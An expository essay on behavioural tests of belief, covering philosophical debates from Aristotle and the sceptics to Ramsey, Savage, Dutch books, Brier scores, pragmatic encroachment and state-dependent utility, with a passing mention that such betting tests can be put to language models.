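# Inferring belief from action: behavioural tests of what an agent believes

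## What does it mean to judge a belief by what someone does?

A behavioural test of belief is a way to work out what someone believes from what they do, without relying on what they say. People run such tests informally every day. Philosophers have used them to argue against sceptics since ancient times, economists have designed bets that measure the strength of a belief as a number, and AI researchers now apply similar methods to machines.

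A man standing beside a frozen pond tells his friend that the ice will hold. The shortest way home is across it, but he walks round the edge, and his friend concludes that he does not believe what he said.

The man's sentence expresses the proposition that the ice will hold, and a proposition is something that can be true or false. He could have expressed the same proposition in German, since philosophers generally take a proposition to be what a sentence expresses, whatever its words (*Belief*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). A belief is the attitude people have when they regard something as true (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, *Belief*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, 2025). A belief in this sense needs no conscious thought, so a person can believe that there is a mug on the desk while thinking about something else.

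Beliefs also seem to vary in strength. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). The philosopher P. M. S. Hacker objects in *Of the Ontology of Belief* that a person can be more or less certain that something is so but cannot believe it more or less. Decision theorists still use credences because they need a number that can vary with the evidence. The man's stated belief is what he says he believes, including any probability he reports when asked. His revealed belief is the belief that best fits his choices, including his walk, given assumptions about what he wants.

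The friend has made some of those assumptions without noticing. Suppose the man's credence that the ice will hold is 0.95. He can say "it will hold" in good faith and still walk round the pond without contradicting himself, because a one-in-twenty chance of falling into freezing water isn't worth taking to save five minutes. Or he may be certain that the ice will hold but want the exercise, or he may have promised his wife to stay off it.

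In general, actions come from beliefs and wants together. In the Stanford entry's example, a person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that the umbrella will keep the water off and does not want to get wet. So an observer can infer the man's belief from his route only by assuming something about what he wants.

### Three claims about belief and action

People who infer beliefs from actions may be relying on any of three claims, which differ a good deal in strength.

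The most modest claim, which I'll call the evidence claim, is that action is evidence of belief. In another of the Stanford entry's examples, a woman boards up her windows, makes some phone calls and stocks up on provisions, and anyone watching has good reason to think she expects a hurricane. The evidence can mislead (she may be leaving for the winter), and more evidence can correct the mistake. Almost everyone accepts the evidence claim. A philosopher who thinks beliefs are representations stored in the head can accept it, because stored representations would affect behaviour. Hacker rejects most theories of what belief is, but he accepts it too, writing that we find out what other people believe by observing what they say and do.

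The much bolder dispositional claim is that to believe something just is to be disposed to act, in suitable circumstances, as if it were true. A disposition is a tendency that exists even when nothing triggers it, as salt is soluble even when it is dry. On this view, a man believes in July that thin ice is dangerous because he would keep off it in January, and his conduct in January would not merely be a sign of a separate, real belief in his head.

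Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher who made the view prominent in 1949, also used thin ice as an example. In the passage that Hacker quotes, believing that the ice is dangerously thin includes telling oneself and others so, objecting when they deny it and drawing conclusions from it, as well as skating warily, shuddering and warning other skaters. Ryle counted speech as conduct, so by his standard the conduct of the man at the pond only partly fits the belief that the ice is thin.

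A thought experiment in the Stanford entry shows why judging belief by behaviour is attractive. An alien called Rudolfo arrives on Earth and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a party activist, behaving in every way like his neighbours. Although nobody knows what is inside his head, it seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points.

The presupposition claim is that some activities make sense only for someone who believes a certain proposition. A woman who searches a drawer for her keys must think that they might be in it. If she says, while still searching, that they are certainly somewhere else, her husband can fairly ask why she is looking. His question is the start of a presupposition argument: if an activity would make no sense without a certain belief, then anyone who engages in it has that belief. If the argument works, he can infer her belief from a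 single search, without watching her for a week and adding up the observations.

Inferring a belief from one search depends on two assumptions. The first is that the search would be pointless without the belief, but she may be searching the drawer only so that her husband will stop asking whether she has tried it. The second is that she is acting sensibly. People sometimes act senselessly, and a woman who keeps searching a drawer she knows is empty may be tired or distracted and have no hidden belief about keys.

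### The sceptic who gets out of bed

The oldest well-known use of such reasoning is in Book Gamma, chapter 4, of Aristotle's *Metaphysics*. Aristotle is arguing against people who claim that the same thing can both be so and not be so, and who will therefore say yes and no to any question. He asks why such a man walks to Megara when he thinks he should, instead of staying at home, and why he does not walk into a well or over a precipice in his path. The man plainly takes care to avoid falling in, so Aristotle concludes that he does not think falling in is equally good and not good.

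A critic could answer that the man merely dislikes falling, and that a dislike is a want, not a judgement. Aristotle's next point partly answers this objection. A man who wants a drink goes for water and not for just anything, so he must judge that one thing is water and another is not. Aristotle concludes only that everyone makes unqualified judgements at least about what is better and worse, if not about everything.

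The Stoics later used a similar idea against sceptics, who suspend judgement about everything. Their objection is called the apraxia challenge, from the Greek for inactivity, and *Scepticism and action* (2010) describes it as arguably the best-known argument against scepticism in antiquity. It rests on a Stoic theory of how action comes about. A person first has an impression, for instance that this path is the one to take. She then either assents to the impression, which means holding it to be true, or withholds assent. According to the Stoics, there is no action without assent. Sceptics withhold assent from everything, so they should be unable to act. *Apraxia, Appearances, and Beliefs* (Grgić, 2016) presents the objection as a dilemma in which living by scepticism would mean total inactivity, and anything the sceptic does is a sign that he has given it up.

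The sceptics had more than one answer. Arcesilaus (315/4–241/40 BCE) led Plato's Academy and began its sceptical phase, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arcesilaus*. *The academic responses to the apraxia objection* sorts his school's replies into two kinds. In one, the Academics denied that action needs assent. Plutarch reports the view that an impression and an impulse are enough, so a person can act when something looks worth doing without first assenting to it. In the other, they argued that people can deliberate and guide their lives sensibly without the specially secure impressions on which the Stoics based knowledge.

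The Pyrrhonists, a separate school of sceptics whose main surviving author is Sextus Empiricus, replied that a person can act by following appearances. If the ice looks thin to a sceptic, he goes round it without forming the opinion that it really is thin. Sextus thought the objection misunderstood his position. On Vogt's reading, the Pyrrhonist does assent to something, but this assent is part of acting and doesn't form a belief.

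The strength of this reply depends largely on the dispositional claim. If believing that the ice is thin is simply being disposed to act as if it were thin, then a sceptic who reliably keeps off ice that looks thin has the belief, whatever he says about appearances. If belief requires something more, such as a settled view about how things really are, he may well lack it. NovoScriptorium's *Ancient Skepticism* (2018) describes another possibility that modern scholars have explored, that the sceptic's life is quite ordinary and the mistake lies with theories on which every action involves a belief that something is good. Much everyday conduct does seem to involve no such belief, since few people form an opinion about a staircase before they go down it.

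The same dispute appears in David Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* (1779). Cleanthes tells the sceptic Philo that the company will learn how sincere his doubts are when the evening ends and they see whether he leaves by the door or the window. A man who truly doubted that bodies fall, or that falling hurts, would have no reason to prefer the door. Cleanthes later makes the charge more general: "Your own conduct, in every circumstance, refutes your principles."

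Philo, who does not claim to live by appearances, admits that the sceptic must act, live and converse like other people, and says the only reason he need give is that he cannot do otherwise. This is a large concession to Cleanthes, because if nature forces certain beliefs on everyone, Philo presumably has them too, and his use of the door proves it. It does not follow that the beliefs are true or that anyone has good grounds for them, which is what Philo was questioning. His conduct can show that he believes in gravity, but the evidence for gravity has to come from somewhere else, so "refutes" is too strong a word.

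### Belief as readiness to act

In these disputes, people used conduct to expose a belief that someone denied having. Few writers before the nineteenth century used conduct to define belief. Hume himself held that a certain feeling distinguishes believing an idea from merely entertaining it. He struggled to describe this feeling and called it force, vivacity or steadiness.

Alexander Bain, a Scottish psychologist, broke with this in 1859. He wrote that belief has no meaning except in reference to our actions, and he tied it to the will instead of to feeling. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce heard friends discuss Bain's definition. Looking back in 1907, he described pragmatism, the philosophy he founded, as "scarce more than a corollary" of it (quoted in Engel 2005, *Belief as a Disposition to Act*). Not all historians accept this account, and Girel argues that even Peirce's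 earliest pragmatist texts did not simply apply Bain's doctrine.

Peirce made the idea more exact by treating a belief as a lasting, mostly unconscious habit that consists in what a person would do, rather than in any list of things they have done. So one walk round one pond cannot settle what the man believes. Peirce also saw that many habits are not beliefs, because a belief also shapes what a person imagines doing. A man who always puts his left leg into his trousers first will probably not picture the left leg when he imagines getting dressed. But if he believes that fire is dangerous and imagines one breaking out beside him, he will also imagine jumping back, and that rehearsal will affect what he does in a real fire.

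In 1904 Peirce added desire to the definition. On this version, to believe a proposition is to have a habit of acting in ways that will produce the results one wants only if the proposition is true. Crossing the pond gets the man home early and dry only if the ice holds, so if he is consistently ready to cross, he would count as believing that it will hold.

The Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite stated the dispositional claim in its simplest form in a 1932 paper. He proposed that to believe a proposition is to entertain it, which requires only understanding the sentence that expresses it, and to be disposed to act as if it were true. In a second paper, in 1946, he treated readiness to act as a test of whether someone's belief is sincere and no longer as part of what belief is, which amounts to a retreat from the dispositional claim to the evidence claim.

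There were good reasons to retreat. The Stanford entry traces one standard objection at least as far back as Roderick Chisholm in 1957. Anyone who tries to define the belief that it is raining by what the believer will do has to add conditions such as "if she wants to stay dry" and "if she believes that umbrellas work". The definition then refers to wants and other beliefs, so it no longer explains belief in terms of behaviour alone. In other cases, a belief may not show in behaviour at all. A Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong may take care never to show it, and a newly paralysed man still has his opinions about the ice.

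Hacker points out that someone who is unsure whether he believes a claim normally looks at the evidence for that claim. If belief were a disposition to act, one would expect him to look at his own past behaviour instead, as he might to find out whether he is bad-tempered.

Most philosophers who still favour the idea have given up the strict version. Some, including Eric Schwitzgebel, count private reactions as part of the disposition, such as feeling surprised or silently saying to oneself what one believes, so the Muscovite still has his belief on their account. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject this revised account too. The dispositional claim remains contested, but anyone inferring a belief from an action can usually rely on the evidence claim alone.

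### The person who denies free will

The evidence claim is of little use against someone who accepts both determinism and free-will scepticism. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including every choice. Free-will scepticism is the view that people lack the kind of freedom that would make them deserve blame or praise. Suppose a woman who holds both views reads a restaurant menu, hesitates between the soup and the fish, and orders the fish. Her companion tells her that she has just shown that she believes in free will after all.

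He cannot mean this as the friend at the pond did. Someone who believed firmly in free will would also read the menu, hesitate and order, so her doing these things is no evidence of which view she holds. Being wrong would also make no difference at the table. If Philo is wrong about falling, leaving by the window will injure him, but she gets the same fish whether or not her choice was free. The dispositional claim doesn't help either until someone explains what acting as if one were free involves beyond choosing a meal in the ordinary way.

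Her companion needs a presupposition argument. Its premise would be that deliberating, or weighing options to decide what to do, makes sense only for someone who believes she is free to take any of them. He could make the same charge later if she haggled over the bill or blamed the waiter for a spill. She can reply, as the ancient sceptics did, that she goes by how the choice appears to her, or say with Philo that she has to eat and cannot help choosing. She can also deny the premise and maintain that a person can weigh soup against fish without any belief about freedom.

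## How can a choice measure a belief?

The man's walk round the pond is equally consistent with a credence of 0.95 or 0.2 that the ice would hold. To measure the credence, an observer has to vary what the person stands to win and lose, and look for the point at which the person's choice changes.

The simplest way to measure a belief through a choice is to offer a bet. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry, and a woman will pay at most 60p for it. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti would have put her credence in rain at 0.6. As the philosopher Titelbaum explains, de Finetti defined a person's degree of belief in an event as the rate at which she would bet on it. De Finetti had the idea in the 1920s and published it in 1937.

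If her credence in rain is p and she pays q for the ticket, she expects to gain 1 − q with probability p and to lose q with probability 1 − p. Her expected gain, the average of these results weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, is p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q. So she should buy at any price below p and be willing to sell at any price above p, which means that the price at which she switches from buying to selling equals her credence.

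Asking her for that price won't work, because a buyer has a reason to name a low one. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, describe a remedy that they compare to the children's rule for sharing a cake, in which one child cuts and the other chooses. The woman names a price, and the other person then decides whether she has to buy the ticket or sell it at that price. If she names 40p, he may make her sell a ticket she thinks is worth 60p for 20p less. If she names 80p, he may make her buy it for 20p more than she thinks it is worth. She can rule out a loss, by her own valuation, only by naming 60p.

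The remedy fails if she can guess what he will do. If she knows he is sure it will rain, she can set the price at 90p and count on him to buy. Pawitan and Lee add that the method assumes that she has an exact price in mind, which few people do, and that the sums are small compared with her wealth.

### Ramsey's way round money

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out a fuller method in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He rejected Hume's view that belief is a feeling, because people feel almost nothing about the things they are surest of. He thought betting was the right approach, but that the stakes should not be money. Suppose a woman has only £100 and a credence of 0.6 in rain. She may well refuse to pay £60 for a ticket worth £100 if it rains, because losing the £60 would leave her unable to pay the rent. An observer who inferred her credence from the price she would pay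 would then underestimate it. Ramsey also saw that some people like or dislike gambling for its own sake, and that offering someone a bet can change their opinion.

To measure an agent's beliefs from her bets, Ramsey needed prizes he could count in utility, a number for how much she values an outcome. The natural way to find her utilities is to see which gambles she accepts, but an observer can't interpret those choices without already knowing how likely she thinks each result is, a circularity that Ramsey's method avoids.

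Ramsey starts with a proposition that he calls ethically neutral, meaning that the agent does not care, for its own sake, whether it is true. Whether a stranger's coin landed heads yesterday probably qualifies, but whether it will rain does not if she has planned a picnic.

He then checks that she believes this proposition to degree one half, without asking her for a number. Suppose she would rather spend a week in Rome than a week at home. The observer offers her two gambles, "Rome if heads, home if tails" and "home if heads, Rome if tails". If she thought heads likelier, she would want Rome to depend on heads. If she doesn't mind which gamble she gets, her credence in heads must be one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* derive this from her indifference. Write x for her credence in heads, and R and H for the utilities of Rome and home:

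xR + (1 − x)H = xH + (1 − x)R, and so (2x − 1)(R − H) = 0.

She prefers Rome, so R − H is not zero, and x has to be one half.

We can now use the coin to build a scale of utility. We assign 100 to Rome and 0 to home, though these numbers are arbitrary, like the fixed points of the Celsius scale. If she is indifferent between a week in Wales for certain and a coin toss between Rome and home, then Wales is halfway, at 50. If she is also indifferent between a week in Paris for certain and a toss between Rome and Wales, then Paris is at 75. Further tosses can fill in the scale as finely as needed.

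The observer can use this scale to measure her credence in other propositions. Suppose she is indifferent between Paris for certain and a gamble that gives her Rome if the ice on the pond would bear a person's weight and a week at home if it would not. Then 75 = 100p, where p is her credence that the ice would hold, so p is 0.75. In general, her credence is the distance on the scale from the worse prize to the sure thing, divided by the distance from the worse prize to the better one. Ramsey required this ratio to be the same whatever prizes the observer used. If holidays give 0.75 and theatre tickets give 0.5, she has no single credence that the ice would hold.

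People seldom choose between such gambles, but Ramsey thought ordinary conduct was full of bets. A person who sets off for the station is betting that the train will run. In another of his examples, a traveller at a crossroads thinks he knows the right road but could cut across the fields to ask someone. Suppose the wrong road would delay him by 40 minutes, and he would go up to 10 minutes out of his way to ask. At that limit, his credence that he is wrong, multiplied by 40, equals 10. That credence is therefore 0.25, and his credence that he has the right road is 0.75.

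In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note of 1929, Ramsey gave up his psychological reading of these probabilities and treated them as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. A credence was no longer something in the traveller's mind that his choices measure, roughly as a thermometer measures heat, but the number that makes his choices consistent with one another. This later reading claims less. It is enough for predicting how far the traveller will walk at the next crossroads, but not for knowing what is going on in his head.

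### Bets that lose whatever happens

Suppose the woman will pay up to 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains, and also up to 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for 1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she gets 1 back and loses 0.20 whatever the weather. A set of bets that loses whatever happens is called a Dutch book.

Smaller errors have the same result. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone with a credence of 0.51 on each side pays $1.02 for a guaranteed return of $1. She also loses money if her credences are too low. If they are 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker buys both tickets from her for $0.80 and collects $1. She is safe only if the two credences add up to 1. Pawitan and Lee credit Ramsey and de Finetti with the general theorem that a person's betting prices are safe from a Dutch book if and only if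 they obey the rules of probability. But Ramsey mentioned the Dutch book only in passing, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers still disagree about what he meant to show by it and whether anyone can make the argument work.

At the least, it shows a conflict in how she values things, even if no bookmaker ever turns up. Taken one at a time, the tickets are worth 1.20 to her, yet she can see that the pair is worth exactly 1. It also shows that no credence accounts for both purchases. Paying 0.60 for the rain ticket fits a credence in rain of at least 0.6, and paying 0.60 for the other ticket fits a credence in rain of at most 0.4. An observer who wants to work out her revealed belief therefore needs her choices to be coherent, at least roughly, before there is anything to work out. (An experimenter can put the same pair of prices to a language model.)

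The Dutch book doesn't show which of her two prices she should change. Coherence also doesn't make a belief sensible. A man in the Sahara whose credence is 0.99 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.01 that it won't is coherent, so no one can make a Dutch book against him, but he will lose money on his bets almost every day.

She could also avoid the loss without changing her mind about the weather, either by refusing to bet at all or by buying one ticket, noticing the trap and turning down the other. The argument relies on the assumption that a price she thinks fair for a single bet stays fair when she already holds other bets. This is reasonable when she is betting pennies, but much less so when she is betting her rent money.

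### Staking one prize on different events

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage set out a way to compare beliefs without first measuring utility. Suppose the woman can choose between $100 if horse A wins and $100 if horse B wins. If she takes the bet on A, she thinks A is more likely to win. If u is the extra utility she gets from $100, she prefers the bet on A when P(A) × u is greater than P(B) × u. Since u is the same on both sides, it cancels, so it makes no difference whether she is rich or poor.

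The method works only if her choice between the two events doesn't depend on which prize is at stake, a condition that *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) states formally. If she would choose A when the prize is a bottle of wine, she must also choose A when the prize is a car. The prize must also be worth as much to her whichever horse wins, an assumption that the next section examines. Pawitan and Lee point out that the race may already be over, as long as she hasn't heard the result, so the method also works for beliefs about the past.

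So far this gives only a ranking. To get a number, the observer can offer the agent a choice between winning the prize if the ice holds and winning it if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is red. If she picks the ice when 94 balls are red and the urn when 96 are red, her credence that the ice will hold is about 0.95.

Savage's axioms, the rules her preferences must obey for this to work, include the sure-thing principle. If she would rather bet on A than on B, adding the same prize for horse C to both bets should not reverse her preference. People often break this rule. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which fits a credence in black below one third. Many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which fits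 a credence in black above one third. No credence in black fits both choices. These people seem to dislike bets whose odds they don't know.

Savage broke his own axioms when he first considered some choices devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. He decided he had made a mistake and corrected his answer, which Pawitan and Lee take as a sign that he meant the axioms as standards for rational choice. But an observer can use such standards to infer people's beliefs only when people actually follow them.

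### Why a quadratic score rewards honesty

All these methods need a series of offers. A forecaster can instead state a number once, if she then pays a penalty that depends on the number and on the weather. Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed in 1950 to score weather forecasts by the square of the error. If she reports r as the probability of rain, her penalty is (1 − r)² if it rains and r² if it stays dry. When her real credence is p, she expects a penalty of

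p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report can change only (r − p)², not p(1 − p). Since (r − p)² is smallest when r equals p, she does best to report exactly what she thinks. If her credence is 0.6, she expects to lose 0.24 by reporting 0.6, 0.25 by reporting 0.5 and 0.40 by claiming to be certain of rain.

Squaring the error is essential. If the penalty were just the size of the error, 1 − r if it rains and r if it doesn't, the honest report of 0.6 would carry an expected penalty of 0.48. Claiming certainty would reduce that to 0.40, so she would do better to exaggerate.

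The incentive to be honest is weak for small errors, since a report that is 0.1 away from her actual belief raises her average penalty by only 0.01. The penalty also has to be in units of utility. If she pays it in money and dislikes risk, she may prefer to say 0.5, because the penalty is then 0.25 whatever the weather. Within those limits, a scored report states a belief and is also a choice with consequences.

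### From a number to plain belief

People usually say that the ice will hold, or that they don't know, rather than state a credence. The obvious way to link belief to credence is with a threshold, so that believing something means having a credence in it above, say, 0.9. Weatherson (2005), in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?*, raises two objections that he thinks are fatal. First, any threshold is arbitrary, since nothing much seems to change between 0.89 and 0.91. Second, a threshold lets someone believe two claims without believing that both are true. Suppose two independent atoms each have a 0.92 chance of decaying within the hour. Someone who knows this would believe of each atom that it will decay, but not that both will, because 0.92 × 0.92 is about 0.85.

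Defenders of the threshold can answer that sensible people do think like this. A careful historian believes every sentence in her book, yet says in the preface that it is bound to contain mistakes. Weatherson replies that the historian doesn't believe every sentence outright and only takes each one to be probably true.

Stephen Morris, an economist, defined belief through preferences without using a threshold. His paper *The logic of belief and belief change* (1996) extended Savage's approach from probabilities to the logic of plain belief. On his definition, which Asheim (2000) calls "Savage-belief" in *Deriving Belief Operators from Preferences*, an agent believes an event E if it is indifferent between any two acts that differ only where E is false. For an agent that maximises expected utility, this means a credence of exactly 1 in E. If its credence that E is false were even 0.01, it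 would care whether it got a prize or a fine in that case. *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* (2023) uses the same definition under a better name, "certain belief".

Asheim shows that under Morris's definition, an agent believes E and believes F exactly when it believes that both are true, which avoids the problem with the atoms. The definition also allows false beliefs. But not caring what happens if an event occurs can look the same as believing that it won't occur. Pawitan and Lee mention a man who has no preference about what happens to his wealth after he dies. If he also didn't care about anything else that happened after his death, the definition would imply that he believes he won't die.

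Weatherson's definition is less strict. He starts from the idea that to believe something is to treat it as true when deciding what to do. On his definition, an agent believes p if supposing that p is true changes none of its preferences, including its preferences given other suppositions it is considering.

If the definition covered every conceivable option, it would make nearly all belief impossible. Weatherson imagines a bet that gives him eternal life in paradise if a statue waves back at him through some quantum accident, and otherwise costs him a penny. He would take the bet, but not on the supposition that the statue will stay still. The unlimited definition therefore implies that he doesn't believe it will stay still, which is absurd. His solution is to count only options that are live, meaning that the agent really could take them, and salient, meaning that the agent takes them seriously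 when deciding. The paradise bet isn't live because nobody is offering it. Gambling large sums on his phone is live but not usually salient.

He adds that the agent's credence must be above one half. Otherwise, a person whose choices don't depend on whether Julius Caesar had breakfast before crossing the Rubicon would believe both that he did and that he didn't.

### Does she still believe that the ice will hold?

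A woman stands at the edge of a pond with a credence of 0.99 that the ice will hold. Crossing safely is worth 1 to her, walking round is worth 0, and drowning is worth −10,000. The expected utility of crossing is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10,000, or −99.01, so she walks round. She would cross only if her credence were above 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. An observer who knows these values can conclude from her choice only that her credence is no higher than about 0.9999. He could learn more at a shallow pond where falling in is worth −10 to her, because if she walked round there too, her credence could be no higher than about 0.91.

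By Morris's definition, she doesn't believe that the ice will hold, and she didn't believe it at home either. What would happen if the ice broke affects her preferences, and it always could while her probability that the ice will hold is only 0.99. This answer is consistent, but it implies that people believe very little about ponds, trains or the weather. It suits a formal model of knowledge better than ordinary talk.

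Weatherson's definition also implies that she doesn't believe the ice will hold, but only because of where she is. She prefers to go round, but would prefer to cross if she supposed that the ice will hold. At the shallow pond, crossing is worth 0.99 − 0.10, or 0.89, so she prefers to cross with or without the supposition, and therefore believes that the ice will hold. At a credence of 0.99, she no longer counts as believing it once the value of a fall is below −99.

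Weatherson applies the same reasoning to a case he adapts from Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath. Harry and Louise run for a train, and a passenger tells them that it is the local, which they want. Both have a credence of about 0.9 that he is right. If he is wrong, Louise loses only a few minutes, but Harry misses the start of his daughter's football match, so Louise should get on and Harry should wait. In Weatherson's view, Louise believes that the train is the local and Harry doesn't, although they have the same evidence and the same credence. He holds that the stakes affect whether a credence amounts to a belief. Some other philosophers conclude from such cases that stakes affect whether a belief is justified, a view called pragmatic encroachment.

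This means that if a neighbour tells the woman at the pond that the water is deeper than she thought, she may stop believing that the ice will hold, although she has learned nothing about the ice. Weatherson notes that if the bets used to measure credences were real options for Harry and Louise, neither of them would believe that the train was the local. So offering someone a bet to find out what she believes may end the belief.

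Weatherson (2024) revises part of the account in *Knowledge*, where he calls it a mistake to have inferred beliefs from the results of a person's deliberation rather than from what she puts into it. The two can differ greatly when someone reasons badly. If the woman takes it as settled that the ice will hold but, in a muddle, walks round anyway, then on the revised account she still believes it will hold. This is plausible, but it makes her route a poorer guide to her belief.

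If the threshold for belief is 0.9, she believes that the ice will hold and sensibly declines to stake her life on it. This is close to how people talk, since "I think it'll hold, but I'm not risking it" is an ordinary remark. But this view still has the arbitrary cut-off and the trouble with the atoms. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, also let practical matters shift a kind of threshold for belief, but not in the way that defenders of encroachment do. Permissivists hold that the same evidence can allow more than one attitude. On such a view, her evidence might allow her either to believe that the ice will hold or to suspend judgement, and the danger would be a reason to suspend judgement.

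These answers agree on what she will do, since her credence and utilities already explain why she walks round, but they differ on what "believes" means. That meaning matters to anyone who wants to accuse her of not believing what she says. If believing that the ice will hold means being certain of it, her walk shows that she doesn't believe it. If it means being highly confident, her walk is no evidence against her, because a highly confident person would also walk round at these stakes.

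## Can a belief be told apart from a desire?

The observer could infer a limit on the woman's credence from her walk round the pond only because the observer knew how much she minded drowning. Usually an observer has to infer both beliefs and desires from the same behaviour. If a man walks straight across the ice, his friend will conclude that he believes it will hold. But a man who wants to drown and believes the ice will break would walk across it too.

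In 1957, Chisholm and the English philosopher Peter Geach both objected to defining belief by behaviour, because any behaviour fits any belief given suitable desires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this difficulty the intentional circle, since nobody can say what a desire makes a person do without also mentioning her beliefs.

A wish to drown is rare, and the friend could look for other signs of it, which would settle most ordinary cases. But the objection also has an exact form that involves no strange desires, and more observation of the same kind doesn't help answer it.

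### Two beliefs behind the same bets

Suppose a woman is indifferent between a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and one that pays £1 if it stays dry. By Savage's method, her credence in rain is 1/2. But suppose a pound is worth twice as much to her in the rain, because she would need a taxi. If her credence in rain is p, the rain ticket is worth 2p to her and the dry ticket is worth 1 − p. These are equal when p is 1/3, so she may think rain only half as likely as dry weather.

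Economists say that her utility is state-dependent, meaning that the value of a prize varies with the state of the world in which she gets it. Write u and v for the value of a pound in the rain and in the dry. Her indifference shows only that

p × u = (1 − p) × v.

Any credence between 0 and 1 satisfies this equation for some ratio of u to v. Even a credence of 0.01 satisfies it if money is worth 99 times as much to her in the rain.

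Observing more bets doesn't help separate her beliefs from her desires. Each prize affects the value of a bet only through the product of her credence in a state and the prize's utility in that state. If we replace her credence p in rain with another number q between 0 and 1, and multiply all her utilities in the rain by p/q and all those in the dry by (1 − p)/(1 − q), every product stays the same. Both descriptions therefore predict the same choice from any list of bets.

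A scored forecast has the same weakness. If her credence in rain is 1/3 and a penalty matters twice as much to her if it rains, her expected loss from reporting r is 1/3 × 2(1 − r)² + 2/3 × r². This is smallest when r is 1/2, so she does best to report 1/2 even though her credence is 1/3.

Savage avoided the problem by assuming that utility does not depend on the state. His axioms rule out a woman who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses in the rain and sunglasses to an umbrella in the dry, because her ranking of the prizes changes. The woman who needs a taxi obeys the axioms, since she prefers £2 to £1 and £1 to nothing in any weather, and her ranking of events is the same whether the prize is £1 or £2. But the number that Savage's method assigns to her isn't her credence. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that the standard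 theorems cannot correctly describe people with state-dependent utilities, and that most people arguably have them. The assumption is especially doubtful at the pond. If she would pay only a little for a ticket that pays £100 if the ice breaks under her, she may trust the ice, or she may just have little use for £100 while drowning.

Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, proposed a way to recover both her credences and her utilities. They added a requirement that her actual preferences be consistent with those she would have if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities. Suppose an experimenter asks her to imagine that the chance of rain is 1/2, and she is then indifferent between £1 if it rains and £2 if it stays dry. Since the two chances are equal, money must be worth twice as much to her in the rain. Her real indifference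 between the two £1 tickets then implies that her credence in rain is 1/3.

The choice of 1/2 was arbitrary, though. According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), the 1983 system therefore does not guarantee a unique answer, but a system first designed by Karni and Schmeidler does. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) develops that system further. The woman ranks ordinary bets and also lotteries over combinations such as "a wet day and £1" and "a dry day and £2". If the two rankings meet certain conditions, they yield her credences even when her utilities depend on the state.

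Economists can therefore remove this ambiguity for a rational agent. But nobody can give a person a wet day as a prize, so the experimenter has to ask her what she would prefer, and gets a stated preference rather than an observed choice.

### Do the numbers describe her mind?

An observer can also keep the agent's desires fixed and ascribe a different kind of belief to her. Savage's result is a representation theorem, which shows that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, exactly one set of probabilities and one set of utilities (apart from the choice of scale) make those preferences maximise expected utility. Zynda (2000) pointed out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless one simply assumes that the agent maximises expected utility.

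Meacham and Weisberg replace each of an agent's credences p with 1/(1 − p) − 2. A credence of 0 becomes −1, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.75 becomes 2, and the number grows without limit as p approaches 1. The new numbers are in the same order as the old ones, so if she stakes a prize on whichever event has the higher number, she chooses as before. To make the same choices between bets with different prizes, she needs a decision rule that converts the numbers back to the original credences before weighing the prizes. Her behaviour is then the same, although her degrees of belief are no longer probabilities.

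One could call this just a change of notation, like giving a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. Zynda holds that the real features of the agent's beliefs are the ones that all such descriptions share. On this view, she does think rain is more likely than snow, but there is no fact about how much more likely she thinks it is.

Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. Nobody has to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. Choosing between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one takes a little longer, presumably because the two credences are closer together. If so, the size of the gap between credences is a real feature of the person's mind, even though it doesn't appear in the ranking. The example also suggests that observers can learn from how long a choice takes, which the theorems don't use.

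Their more basic complaint is that an agent can be described as having certain beliefs and desires without having them. They imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows how to endanger her, yet he still prefers to do what keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him his old beliefs and desires, which he no longer has. A critic can object that such a mind is impossible. Perhaps it is, but that objection relies on an assumption about how minds work that isn't part of the theorem.

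In 2007, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek described a Zen monk so detached that he does not prefer any option to any other. He presumably still thinks that the sun will rise tomorrow and that a coin is as likely to land heads as tails. He seems to have credences, but his choices cannot reveal them.

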